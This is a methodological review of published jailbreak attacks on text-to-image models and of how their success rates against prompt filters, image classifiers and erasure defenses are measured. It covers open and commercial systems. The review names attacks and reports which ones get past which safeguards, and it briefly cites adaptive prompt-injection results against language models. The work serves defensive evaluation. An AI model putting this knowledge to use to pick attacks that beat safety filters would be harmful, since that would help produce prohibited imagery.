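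| Defense | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | SneakyPrompt | DACA | SGT | PGJ | MJA | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 28 | 32 | 38 | 14 | 37 | 37 | 74 | 37 | 74 |
| Text classifier | 4 | 6 | 53 | 22 | 15 | 5 | 80 | 26 | 80 |
| Latent Guard | 79 | 76 | 72 | 72 | 82 | 83 | 91 | 79 | 91 |
| GuardT2I | 49 | 62 | 13 | 57 | 16 | 65 | 82 | 49 | 82 |
| Image classifier | 79 | 82 | 86 | 71 | 81 | 80 | 89 | 81 | 89 |
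| CLIP image filter | 71 | 73 | 83 | 70 | 73 | 72 | 88 | 76 | 88 |
| Built-in safety checker | 64 | 71 | 76 | 68 | 71 | 69 | 81 | 71 | 81 |
| Text classifier + CLIP image filter | 3 | 6 | 49 | 21 | 12 | 4 | 79 | 25 | 79 |
| SLD-Strong | 70 | 64 | 55 | 35 | 56 | 52 | 69 | 57 | 70 |
| SLD-Max | 61 | 51 | 50 | 29 | 44 | 39 | 58 | 47 | 61 |
| MACE | 73 | 76 | 71 | 64 | 70 | 70 | 81 | 72 | 81 |
| SAFREE | 85 | 81 | 69 | 60 | 73 | 72 | 79 | 74 | 85 |
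| SafeGen-Strong | 68 | 48 | 55 | 40 | 54 | 49 | 66 | 54 | 68 |
| SafeGen-Max | 56 | 60 | 46 | 29 | 41 | 37 | 54 | 46 | 60 |

Zhang and colleagues see a clear trade-off between two groups of attacks. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion keep the prohibited meaning fairly explicit, and their success rates averaged 69% and 63% against the six alignment-based settings. SneakyPrompt, DACA, SGT and PGJ disguise the request more and averaged between 43% and 58%, presumably because a vaguer prompt gives an altered model less information about the prohibited content. The order partly reverses against the text classifier, which held the two explicit attacks to 4% and 6%, while SneakyPrompt reached 53%.

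The advantage of disguise against text filters is much less consistent, though. PGJ did no better against the text classifier than MMA-Diffusion, and DACA had the lowest success rate against the keyword list. GuardT2I stopped SneakyPrompt and SGT far more often than it stopped MMA-Diffusion. MJA doesn't fit the trade-off either, since it did well against both types of defense.

The image filters look weak here partly because of the test's mix of content. In the paper's appendix, the CLIP image filter flagged at least one of four images for 78% of sexual prompts, but for only 4% of violent, 2% of disturbing and 12% of illegal ones. A filter that blocked every sexual image and nothing else would still let through 75% of a test like this. SafeGen has the same disadvantage because it targets sexually explicit content.

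### Sexual content only

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, introduced MIND, an attack that uses a system's responses to infer what kind of defense it has. They compared it with six other attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 95 sexual prompts from I2P and NudeNet as the judge. They ran MIND with two different language models, and this table shows the better result for each defense. Qwen3Guard is a language-model guard that reads the prompt. All figures are percentages:

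| Defense | MMA-Diffusion | SneakyPrompt | DACA | Ring-A-Bell | MJA | JailFuzzer | MIND | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 96.8 | 29.5 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 27.4 | 64.2 | 100 | 49.8 |
| Text classifier | 42.1 | 28.4 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 24.2 | 28.4 | 88.4 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 100 | 25.3 | 23.2 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 67.4 | 100 | 56.4 |
| Image classifier | 95.8 | 37.9 | 17.9 | 53.7 | 15.8 | 37.9 | 100 | 51.3 |
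| CLIP image filter | 76.8 | 27.4 | 12.6 | 39.0 | 28.4 | 40.0 | 99.0 | 46.2 |
| Built-in safety checker | 49.5 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 2.1 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 89.5 | 27.4 |
| SLD | 35.8 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 55.8 | 17.6 |
| ESD | 20.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 36.8 | 10.1 |
| SafeGen | 14.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 34.7 | 10.5 |
| SafetyDPO | 39.0 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.6 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 61.1 | 20.5 |
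| Safety checker + SLD | 35.8 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 57.9 | 18.9 |
| Safety checker + text classifier + SLD | 4.2 | 5.3 | 0 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 24.2 | 6.8 |

In this study, attacks succeeded less often against alignment-based defenses than against filters. Mean success rates were between 10% and 21% for the alignment-based defenses and at least 27% for every filter. The strongest attack reached 35% to 61% against the alignment-based defenses and at least 88% against the filters.

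The results show only weak evidence of a trade-off between explicit and disguised attacks. MJA got 23 prompts past the text classifier, compared with 4 for Ring-A-Bell, while Ring-A-Bell succeeded with 9 prompts against SLD, compared with 3 for MJA. But MJA did slightly better than Ring-A-Bell against ESD and SafeGen, and MMA-Diffusion beat the other five older attacks against every defense, including the text filters.

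The ranking of the attacks also depends on the content. Yang and colleagues tested 100 prompts about weapons and conflict in addition to the sexual ones. Against SLD, SneakyPrompt succeeded on 58% of the weapons and conflict prompts but only 6% of the sexual prompts, while MMA-Diffusion succeeded on 20% and 36%, respectively. So neither study supports a general rule about which attacks beat erasure, although an explicit attack was the most successful of the older attacks on sexual content.

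MIND uses NudeNet to guide its search, which could inflate its measured success rate. When Yang and colleagues rescored some of the images with a Falcons.ai classifier, MIND's success rate fell from 100% to 84% against the image classifier but rose slightly against SLD and ESD. Exploiting NudeNet's mistakes therefore seems to explain little of MIND's lead.

### Mean or worst case

In the MJA study, the best defense depends on whether one compares mean or worst-case results. The text classifier has the lowest mean attack success rate of any single defense, at 26%, compared with 47% for SLD-Max and 46% for SafeGen-Max. But its highest rate is 80%, compared with 61% for SLD-Max and 60% for SafeGen-Max.

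If attack $j$ has success rate $a_j$ and makes up a share $w_j$ of all attempts, the two summaries are

$$\text{mean} = \sum_j w_j a_j, \qquad \text{worst case} = \max_j a_j$$

The mean is the right measure for estimating how many harmful images a service will release, provided the weights match how often its users try each attack. The means in the tables give every attack the same weight, which is arbitrary. Suppose instead that MJA accounts for a share $w$ of attempts and the other six attacks split the rest evenly. The text classifier then has a lower mean than SLD-Max if $w$ is below about 56%. A hosted service could estimate the weights from its logs, but they would change as users learned which attack worked.

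The worst case is more useful when attackers can choose their method, as they can once someone has published code for an effective one. It also suits harms so serious that a developer can't accept even a few successful attacks, such as sexual images of children, where a defense that stops six attacks but fails against a seventh is inadequate.

The measured worst case is only a lower bound on the real one, because someone may invent a better attack. Here, a single new attack, MJA, reversed the ranking. Without it, the text classifier's worst result would be SneakyPrompt's 53%, and the classifier would beat SLD-Max and SafeGen-Max on both measures.

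An attacker could also try all seven methods on each request. If $x_{kj}$ is 1 when attack $j$ succeeds on request $k$, the success rate for that attacker is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_j x_{kj}$$

This is at least 80% for the text classifier and at least 61% for SLD-Max, but both could be much higher. SLD-Max could even do worse than the text classifier if different attacks succeeded on different requests, but the published averages don't show which requests each attack succeeded on.

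### Combined defenses

Layers help most when they fail on different prompts. MMA-Diffusion's results in the MIND study are a good example, because its prompts don't depend on feedback from the defense:

| Defense | Successful prompts (of 95) | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 40 | 42.1% |
| Safety checker + SLD | 34 | 35.8% |
| All three | 4 | 4.2% |

Let $T$ be the share of MMA-Diffusion's prompts that pass the text classifier. Every success has to pass it, so $T$ is at least 42.1%. If passing the classifier had no connection with beating the other two layers, the combined success rate would be

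$$T \times 35.8\% \ge 42.1\% \times 35.8\% \approx 15.1\%$$

That is at least 14 prompts, but only 4 of the 95 succeeded. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 10%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the shortfall. The other layers seem to have been able to stop most of the prompts that got past the text classifier, possibly because prompts mild enough to pass it also tend to produce milder images.

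The safety checker and SLD overlap much more. MMA-Diffusion succeeded on all 95 prompts when Qwen3Guard was the only defense, so its prompts almost always produce nudity on the unaltered model. With the safety checker alone, 49.5% of them succeeded, and with SLD alone, 35.8% did. If the two defenses worked independently, combining them would have cut the rate to about 18%, but it stayed at 35.8%, so adding the safety checker to SLD didn't help against this attack.

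These figures come from few prompts and are noisy. Adding the safety checker to SLD appears to raise the number of prompts on which MJA succeeds from 3 to 8. A filter can't make a fixed set of images more harmful, so the increase must come from new random images or a new search for prompts. Differences of about five prompts therefore mean little in this table, and the combined results for SneakyPrompt, MJA and JailFuzzer are too small to test for independence.

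MIND still succeeded on 24.2% of prompts against all three layers. For the same version of MIND, the independence calculation gives at least 46%, so the combination again did better than expected. But the calculation is less meaningful here than for MMA-Diffusion, because MIND searches for new prompts against each set of defenses.

In the MJA study, adding the CLIP image filter to the text classifier lowered the mean success rate only from 26% to 25%, since the image filter on its own let through 83% to 100% of each attack's prompts.

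### Why the two studies disagree

The conflict is clearest for the text classifier, since both studies used the same public one. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, offer a third set of figures for a text classifier on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Theirs use I2P prompts with Q16 as the judge:

| Attack | Zhang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
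|---|---|---|---|
| MJA | 80% | 24% | – |
| SneakyPrompt | 53% | 28% | 61% |
| DACA | 22% | 1% | 4% |
| PGJ | 5% | – | 44% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 6% | 42% | 61% |
| JailFuzzer | – | 28% | 78% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 4% | 4% | 5% |

The studies agree only on Ring-A-Bell. (Wen and colleagues' figures deserve less weight, because some of the rates in their text differ from those in their table by ten points.)

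The base model is unlikely to be the main cause. Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Yang and colleagues used 1.5, which are closely related. Wen and colleagues also used 1.4, but their success rate for MMA-Diffusion was ten times Zhang and colleagues'. Wen and colleagues left the built-in safety checker on, which should have lowered their rate.

The mix of content explains some of the gap for MJA. Zhang and colleagues' 80% covers four kinds of content, and MJA was least successful on the sexual prompts. They report results by content type for the text classifier combined with the CLIP image filter, where MJA succeeded on 68% of sexual prompts and 91% of violent ones. Yang and colleagues' 24% should therefore be compared with about 68%, or slightly more without the image filter, which still leaves a gap of at least 44 points.

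The two studies also used different prompts. Zhang and colleagues chose requests that state the harm explicitly, and the text classifier flagged 96% of them before any attack. Yang and colleagues chose I2P prompts with a nudity score above 50. If that score describes the images rather than the wording, a text filter may have passed many of these prompts even before an attack. This could explain why MMA-Diffusion got past the keyword list on 97% of prompts in Yang and colleagues' study but only 32% in Zhang and colleagues'. Both studies cite the same word list, which always produces the same result for the same text, so the adversarial prompts must have been different. But milder requests should have helped MJA as well, and its success rate was much lower.

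Neither table includes the no-attack baseline, so it is unclear how much of MMA-Diffusion's 42% came from the attack.

The query budget could also explain the gap, but only if it was extremely small. MJA generates 49 candidate prompts and usually needs about eight queries to find one that works, and in Zhang and colleagues' own tests an average of seven queries was enough to reach 73%. Yang and colleagues report giving all the attacks comparable query settings.

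Yang and colleagues may also have run a weaker version of MJA. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing MJA's language model lowered its success rate against the text classifier from 80% to 68%. Results against the other defenses also suggest a weaker version. Yang and colleagues' MJA never exceeded a 31% success rate against any defense, even an image classifier that had let through all of Zhang and colleagues' MJA prompts. Yang and colleagues' prompts seem to have produced few nude images in the first place, so better filtering probably doesn't explain the low rates.

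How the studies scored the images could also affect their results. MJA's prompts produce nudity only with some starting noise, so its success rate would be higher in a study that scored the image that ended the search than in one that generated a new image from the same prompt.

Zhang and colleagues measured an even higher rate for MJA on sexual prompts, 75%, with their second judge, InternVL2. But they checked InternVL2 only on images from prompts meant to be harmful, which can't show how often it flags harmless images. Its agreement with NudeNet is therefore weak evidence that the high rate is right.

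No single cause accounts for all the differences, and the papers don't give enough detail to work out how much each cause contributes. MJA, MIND and CRACK, the attack by Wen and colleagues, each have the best overall results in the paper that introduced them. Researchers know their own attack best and have more reason to tune it than to tune rival attacks, so an attack's success rate in someone else's comparison may be too low.

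### Adaptive and transferred attacks

An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the defense being tested. A transferred attack reuses prompts made against another system, so it may fail because of problems that a determined attacker could easily fix.

Only two of the seven attacks in the MJA study, SneakyPrompt and MJA, query the defended system while searching for a prompt. Separating them from the other five changes how the text classifier looks:

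| Defense | Mean of the five attacks without queries | SneakyPrompt | MJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 10% | 53% | 80% |
| SLD-Max | 45% | 50% | 58% |
| GuardT2I | 50% | 13% | 82% |

The text classifier's low mean attack success rate comes mostly from attacks that could not query it and adapt. SLD-Max does about as badly against attacks that query the defense as against those that don't. Some of the advantage of querying comes from having more tries. Access to the target also does not guarantee success, since SneakyPrompt succeeded only 13% of the time against GuardT2I.

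Zhang and colleagues also measured how well MJA's prompts transfer. They made the prompts against Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the text classifier and the CLIP image filter, and then reused them on two other models with the same filters:

| Content | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 68% | 47% | 51% |
| Violent | 91% | 90% | 93% |
| Disturbing | 84% | 80% | 78% |
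| Illegal | 69% | 58% | 52% |

Violent prompts transferred almost perfectly to the newer models, while the success rate for sexual prompts fell by about 20 points. That drop alone doesn't show that the newer models are safer, because an attack made directly against them might have done as well as the original did on version 1.4.

An attack that transfers poorly between models can also make a weak defense look strong. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), which introduces an erasure method, tested several methods with prompts from the attack UnlearnDiffAtk. UCE was relatively weak on ordinary prompts, but under attack it had the best or second-best result on three of the four erasure tasks. The paper attributes such inconsistencies to the attack's limited transfer between models and calls for adversarial tests designed for SDXL-Turbo. An attacker can always send the original request instead, so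 their best success rate is never lower than the no-attack baseline.

In general, if $A$ is the set of attacks in a test, then

$$\max_{a \in A} \text{ASR}(a) \le \text{ASR of the best possible attack}$$

One attack with a high success rate is enough to prove that a defense can fail, but if every attack has a low rate, the attacks may just have been poor.

The best evidence of how large the difference can be comes from language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model reads. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defense and given plenty of computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defenses that rely on added instructions, fixed attacks had succeeded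 as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The team checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks weren't just exploiting the scoring.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), a later study of prompt injection, found a smaller but still large effect. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defenses that had low attack success rates under fixed attacks. Neither study covers image generators, where an attack also has to make the model produce an image, so the size of the increase may be different there.

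Some image studies do include adaptive tests. *PromptSafe* (2025), which presents a defense that adjusts its strength to the prompt, reports that the share of unsafe images rose from 6.25% to 9.13% when the attack targeted the defense's own embeddings. *SafeRedir* (2026) reports separate results for paraphrased prompts, a standard attack, and a version of that attack also designed to fool the defense's detector. Separate results like these are more informative than one average. Still, a small increase in unsafe images can mean either that the defense is robust or that its developers didn't attack it hard. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues recommend giving the attacker substantial resources.

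Transferred attacks are still worth testing, because some real attackers will reuse published prompts or avoid contact with the target. *Mind the Gap* (2026) introduces an attack that prepares its prompts entirely on public substitute models, so the target service has no failed attempts to detect. Results from testing transferred attacks apply only to attackers who use them.

### When two success rates can be compared

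Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two rates to estimate quantities that are worth comparing. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to estimate its quantity accurately.

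To check the first condition, they propose writing down a threat model with three parts: what counts as success, which requests the attacker wants to fulfill, and what access and resources the attacker has. The two figures for MJA against the text classifier differ on at least the second part. Zhang and colleagues' 80% comes from explicit requests for four kinds of content, and Yang and colleagues' 24% comes from a different set of requests for sexual images, so the figures could both be accurate and still differ.

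Two rows from the same table are easier to compare because they share the same requests and judge. But the judge's errors can differ between defenses even when its overall accuracy is the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

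This problem may appear in the MJA study. Mean success rates measured with InternVL2 are 2 to 5 points higher than those measured with NudeNet and Q16 in the filter settings, and 8 to 11 points higher in the alignment-based settings. Altered models may produce more ambiguous or distorted pictures, which would make the judges disagree more often.

The choice of judge also changes some rankings. The text classifier's worst result is higher than SLD-Strong's according to NudeNet and Q16 (80% compared with 70%), but lower according to InternVL2 (82% compared with 88%). Human labels for a sample from each type of defense would show which judge to trust.

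Requiring the image to match the request also affects the two types of defense differently. Yang and colleagues counted MIND's successes again, this time requiring a CLIP similarity of at least 0.26. For one version of MIND, the success rate fell from 88% to 82% against the text classifier and from 52% to 39% against SLD. About a quarter of the successes against SLD were therefore harmful images that didn't match the request closely enough.

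A fair test of a filter against an erasure method would therefore need to:

- use the same base model, requests and number of images per request for both
- include the unaltered requests, with and without each defense
- adapt the attacks to each defense with the same budget, and score the finished prompts on new images
- check the judge against people separately for each defense and attack
- set both defenses to an acceptable cost for harmless users.

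The last condition is the hardest to meet, because defenses affect harmless requests in different ways. A filter refuses some of them, while an altered model may answer all of them with slightly worse pictures. Both effects could be captured by the share of harmless requests that end in a satisfactory image, as judged by people or a reliable model. Neither the MJA study nor the MIND study matched the defenses on such a measure. SLD-Max and SafeGen-Max did better than their milder versions in the MJA results, but those results don't show how much the stronger settings reduced image quality.

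Researchers could make later comparisons much easier by publishing the outcome for each request, attack and image. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because reanalyzing existing logs was not enough. With detailed results, others could change the weights, apply another judge or count only the requests that two studies share.

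## Tests of commercial image generators

Only the company that runs a commercial image generator knows which defenses are active, whereas researchers testing an open model choose the defenses and can switch them off one at a time. Published jailbreak success rates on commercial services range from 0% to 92%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers count successes.

### What a tester can see from outside

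A tester sends a prompt and gets back an image, an error or a written refusal. These responses are enough to calculate an attack success rate (ASR), but they rarely show which layer stopped a failed prompt. MIND, the attack by Yang and colleagues, therefore relies on guesses, treating a written refusal as a sign of a prompt filter and a black or blurred image as a sign of an image filter.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes two separate checks that can stop a request before the service generates an image. The user may see much the same message whichever check blocked the request, so a guess about which one caused a refusal could easily be wrong.

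A tester can sometimes narrow down the cause by changing one visible part of the system. *PC2* (Choi, Seo and colleagues, 2026) attacked the image model gpt-image-1 through web interfaces with three different chat models in front of it. On the same 240 requests, the ASR was 86.25% with GPT-4o, 68.33% with GPT-5 and 76.25% with GPT-5.1. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is too large to be chance, and the image model was the same, so the cause is probably the chat model or some filter that OpenAI runs alongside it, though the results can't show which. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 could be noise.

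Companies also change their services, often without announcing it. Kharlapenko and colleagues report that companies often patch their systems against adversarial prompts that used to work. Choi and colleagues used the latest models as of November 12, 2025, and checked on November 25 that their attack still worked, but that is weak evidence that it would work a year later. Announced changes also come quickly. OpenAI's card for Images 2.0 dates from April 2026, and the company released version 2.5 in September and version 2.6 in November.

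An attack can stop working for the same reason. PGJ relies on GPT-4 to reword requests, and GPT-4 now refuses to do it, so Kharlapenko and colleagues had to substitute another language model to test PGJ. Their version reached 96% on an open image model, close to the original paper's 100%, so the substitution probably weakened the attack little.

The samples are small because every attempt costs money and the images a tester is trying to get violate the service's usage policies. OpenAI suspends some accounts that show a pattern of biological misuse, and a tester working without permission might look like any other attacker. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran their larger experiments on their own copy of FLUX.2 to save money, and left out Midjourney because it has no public API.

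To repeat a test exactly, another team would need the same prompts, model, filters and starting noise. On a commercial service, they can control at most the prompts, and researchers often don't publish those. Kharlapenko and colleagues plan to release their code but not the prompts that worked, to prevent misuse. Another team could repeat their search for adversarial prompts but could not check whether the original prompts still work.

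### Low success rates in the RISE study

Kharlapenko and colleagues at the company White Circle tested their attack, RISE, on several commercial services. RISE needs only black-box access and uses a language model to write the prompts. It makes 2,500 image requests during an automated search, then another 1,500 that reuse the most successful approaches without further changes.

Each prompt gets three images and counts as a success if at least one is an explicit violation. The denominator is every prompt tried in that stage. OpenAI's GPT-Image models offer two moderation settings, and the main results use the stricter default, "auto", rather than "low". These are the rates for nudity:

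| Service | Search stage, according to Gemini | Search stage, confirmed by people | Reuse stage, according to Gemini | Reuse stage, confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 11.8% | 5.2% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 10.3% | 5.7% | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 2.3% | 1.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| Leonardo.ai | 46.1% | 40.1% | – | – |

The paper's headline figure, a human-verified ASR of up to 13%, covers only the first three services. Leonardo.ai let through far more.

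At three images per prompt, 1,500 requests cover only about 500 prompts, which gives 95% intervals of roughly 11% to 17% for DALL·E 3, 7% to 12% for Nano Banana 2 and 2% to 5% for GPT-Image-2. The real uncertainty is larger, because the prompts for each service come from just five approaches, and prompts from the same approach will tend to succeed or fail together. The table also reflects only one search per service, so a low rate could partly reflect a poor search. On FLUX.2, where the team ran three searches, the results varied little (a mean of 4.75% with a standard deviation of 0.41 percentage points).

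The 13% also applies only to nudity. RISE's success rates for other harms were often higher:

| Kind of content | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

People confirmed the successes for nudity and for self-injury on DALL·E 3. The other figures are much rougher because they are Gemini's rates multiplied by its estimated precision. For hate and suicide on the two newer services, one person labeled 30 high-scoring images per run to estimate that precision.

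GPT-Image-2 had the lowest rate for nudity but more than three times DALL·E 3's rate for graphic violence. The attack on DALL·E 3 used a different language model for violence and self-injury, because the usual one had found too few violations. That change should have raised DALL·E 3's rates, so it doesn't explain why they are lower.

### Earlier attacks on the same services

Older attacks did much worse than RISE on DALL·E 3. SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt succeeded 92% to 100% of the time when Kharlapenko and colleagues ran them on open models, but none produced a human-confirmed success on DALL·E 3. The attacks' own judges also found no successes there, so stricter judging can't explain the drop. DALL·E 3's defenses probably stop these attacks.

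The team also tried 2,048 published prompts from an attack called DREAM. Gemini classified about 0.8% as successful on DALL·E 3, and none succeeded on GPT-Image-2. The team's own version of JANUS failed on DALL·E 3 with all three sets of starting prompts. This is weaker evidence because JANUS's code and original starting prompts weren't available.

RPG-RT had reported a 31.33% success rate on DALL·E 3. In the new test, Gemini judged only 0.3% of its images successful, or 1.7% after the team retrained RPG-RT with Gemini's scores as the reward. The original test used ten hand-picked prompts that are not public, while the new one used 33 of RPG-RT's publicly released prompts. If the original test also made 30 images per prompt, 94 successes out of 300 would give 31.33%. With only ten prompts, a different selection could have given a very different result even with the same judge.

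The FGPI paper reported a success rate of 85.71% on DALL·E 3. Kharlapenko and colleagues found a large drop when they changed the judge, but they tested their own version of FGPI on FLUX.2, so their result is only indirect evidence against the DALL·E 3 figure. An unreliable judge may have inflated that figure too, but nobody can tell by how much without the original images. DALL·E 3's filters may also have changed since the original test.

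### Why MIND's rates are so much higher

Yang and colleagues report much higher rates for MIND on commercial services, using the same 95 sexual prompts as in their tests of open models:

| Service | ASR | ASR if the image must also match the request |
|---|---|---|
| Wan-2.5 | 91.6% | 81.1% |
| Seedream-5.0 | 86.3% | 72.6% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 70.5% | 57.9% |

The nearest comparison in the RISE study is Nano Banana 2, another Google model, where 9.5% of prompts worked. MIND's figure is the share of original requests for which a search found a working prompt, trying five at a time for up to ten rounds. The two figures do not necessarily contradict each other, because they count different things.

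RISE's result can be roughly converted to MIND's rule. If 9.5% of prompts produced at least one explicit image in three tries, then between 3.2% and 9.5% of the individual images were explicit. With 50 independent tries at those rates, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - 0.032)^{50} \approx 80\% \quad\text{to}\quad 1 - (1 - 0.095)^{50} \approx 99\%$$

The true figure would be lower, because some requests are much harder than others. Still, RISE might have scored as high as MIND or higher under MIND's counting rule, so the services behind the 9.5% and 70.5% figures could have similar defenses.

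Another problem is the judge, NudeNet, which scored MIND's sexual images (Q16 scored only the violent ones). An attack counted as successful as soon as the detector flagged an image. Kharlapenko and colleagues checked NudeNet on 164 images from Nano Banana Pro, which appears to be the model that Yang and colleagues call Gemini-3-pro. NudeNet found 3 of the 26 explicit images and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 138.

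With a false-positive rate of 1.4%, there is a 52% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 images, which MIND would record as a success. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on two images from a set with many near misses. NudeNet also has low recall, so it may have missed explicit images that MIND produced. The true success rate could therefore be well below 70.5% or above it.

The results also lack a baseline for unaltered requests. Many I2P prompts are not clearly prohibited, so some of the 67 successes on Gemini-3-pro may not have needed an attack.

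The two studies agree about SneakyPrompt, which succeeded on one of 95 requests on Gemini-3-pro and none on DALL·E 3. Settling the disagreement about the newer attacks would require human labels for MIND's successful images and a test of both attacks on the same service, at the same time, with the same number of tries.

### Harmful text and political images

A picture can be harmful because of the words in it, such as a forged notice or a phishing message. Ying and colleagues tested this on seven image models with 150 harmful requests from two sets made for language models. Their black-box attack could revise each prompt up to twice, and GPT-4o judged the results. The table combines the two sets of requests:

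| Model | Unaltered requests | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 21% | 49% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 22% | 53% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 26% | 62% |
| Qwen-Image (open) | 27% | 68% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23% | 69% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 30% | 77% |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 (open) | 29% | 88% |

The paper's own average, 65.57%, weights the two sets equally. At least a fifth of the requests succeeded on every model without an attack, so the services seem to check for harmful writing in pictures much less carefully than for nudity. A low rate here can also mean that a model renders text badly. OpenAI's models had the lowest rates, but the test can't show how much of that comes from their filters.

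Ying and colleagues also built a prompt filter to stop such attacks. It blocked 64 of 100 attack prompts and 4 of 200 harmless ones. The attack had not been adapted to this filter, so a determined attacker could probably get more than 36 of 100 prompts through.

Choi and colleagues tested 240 requests for politically sensitive pictures of 36 public figures, such as a politician holding an extremist flag. ChatGPT blocked every unaltered request, so the 86% success rate with GPT-4o was due entirely to their attack. On a subset of 121 requests, their attack succeeded 87.6% of the time, while the best of three older attacks reached 8.3%. The older attacks were at a disadvantage because they tend to produce pictures of anonymous people, and success required the person to be recognizable.

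Adding a prompt filter and an image filter cut the attack success rate from 86% to 11%. Choi and colleagues designed this defense against their own attack, so it might do worse against a different one. A developer would also need to know how often the filters block harmless pictures of politicians, since many people ask for those.

### How OpenAI measures its own systems

A company can run tests that outsiders can't, because it can turn off its own filters. For the card on Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce prohibited images of many kinds. It generated the images, had an automated grader decide which ones broke its rules, and then checked whether each layer would have caught them. The grader's verdict was the consensus of ten judgments. OpenAI tested both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request first:

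| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the image layer | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the prompt layer | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of violating images | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

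(OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once in thinking mode, because the first run produced too few violating images to measure the filters well.)

The last row is the closest to an academic ASR, and by that measure the two modes look equally safe. However, the thinking model made far fewer violating images because it is trained to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures, while the filters missed a larger share of the violating images it did make. An outsider would see only the final rates, so they could not detect this difference.

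The test also measures what share of the prompts that actually produce harmful images the filter would block, which the academic studies of prompt filters don't measure. In standard mode, OpenAI's prompt layer caught 77.2% of them and its image layer caught 87.3%. If the two layers made mistakes independently, about 20 violating images would have got past both. In fact 27 did, so the layers share some weaknesses, but adding the prompt layer still cut the number of missed images from 87 to 27.

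OpenAI reports the same results as 99.1% "safe output" in standard mode. That figure counts as safe every image that was harmless before any filter acted, so adding weaker prompts to the test would raise it without any improvement in the filters. The share of violating images caught, 96.1%, is a better measure of the filters. Both figures depend on OpenAI's grader, because any violating image it missed is not among the 685, and the filters may well miss the same kinds of images.

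OpenAI changed the format for Images 2.5. The September card divides the prompts into those that gave a safe image, those that the safeguards blocked and those that led to an unsafe image being shown:

| Model | Unsafe image shown | Blocked | Safe image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 1.64% | 23.1% | 75.2% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 1.41% | 19.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst | 1.09% | 21.9% | 77.0% |

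All three models received the same prompts, which makes this a better comparison than most academic ones. None of the differences in their rates of unsafe images was statistically significant. The rate for Images 2.0 is almost twice the 0.87% in the April card, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. The prompts, the grader or the safeguards could have changed, so it isn't safe to compare figures from different cards, even when they come from the same company.

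Some categories in the September card are small. The percentages for extremism are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, so the newer models' rate of 0.00% would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with 193 prompts, with four unsafe images from Images 2.0 and one from Sunburst.

Neither of these 2026 cards gives a rate of wrongful refusals, so a reader can't tell whether a lower rate of unsafe images came from better filters or just stricter ones. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-4o's image generator did include that rate, and refusals by the chat model more than doubled it.

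The company's tests and the academic ones differ in several other ways:

| Test | What counts as a success | Counted per | Prompts tuned against the service | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Images 2.0 | A violating image that both layers miss | Image | No | Automated grader |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues, main results | An explicit image among three | Prompt | Yes | People |
| Yang and colleagues, sexual content | An image flagged during the search | Request | Yes | NudeNet |
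| Ying and colleagues | Harmful text in the image, after up to two revisions | Request | Yes | GPT-4o |

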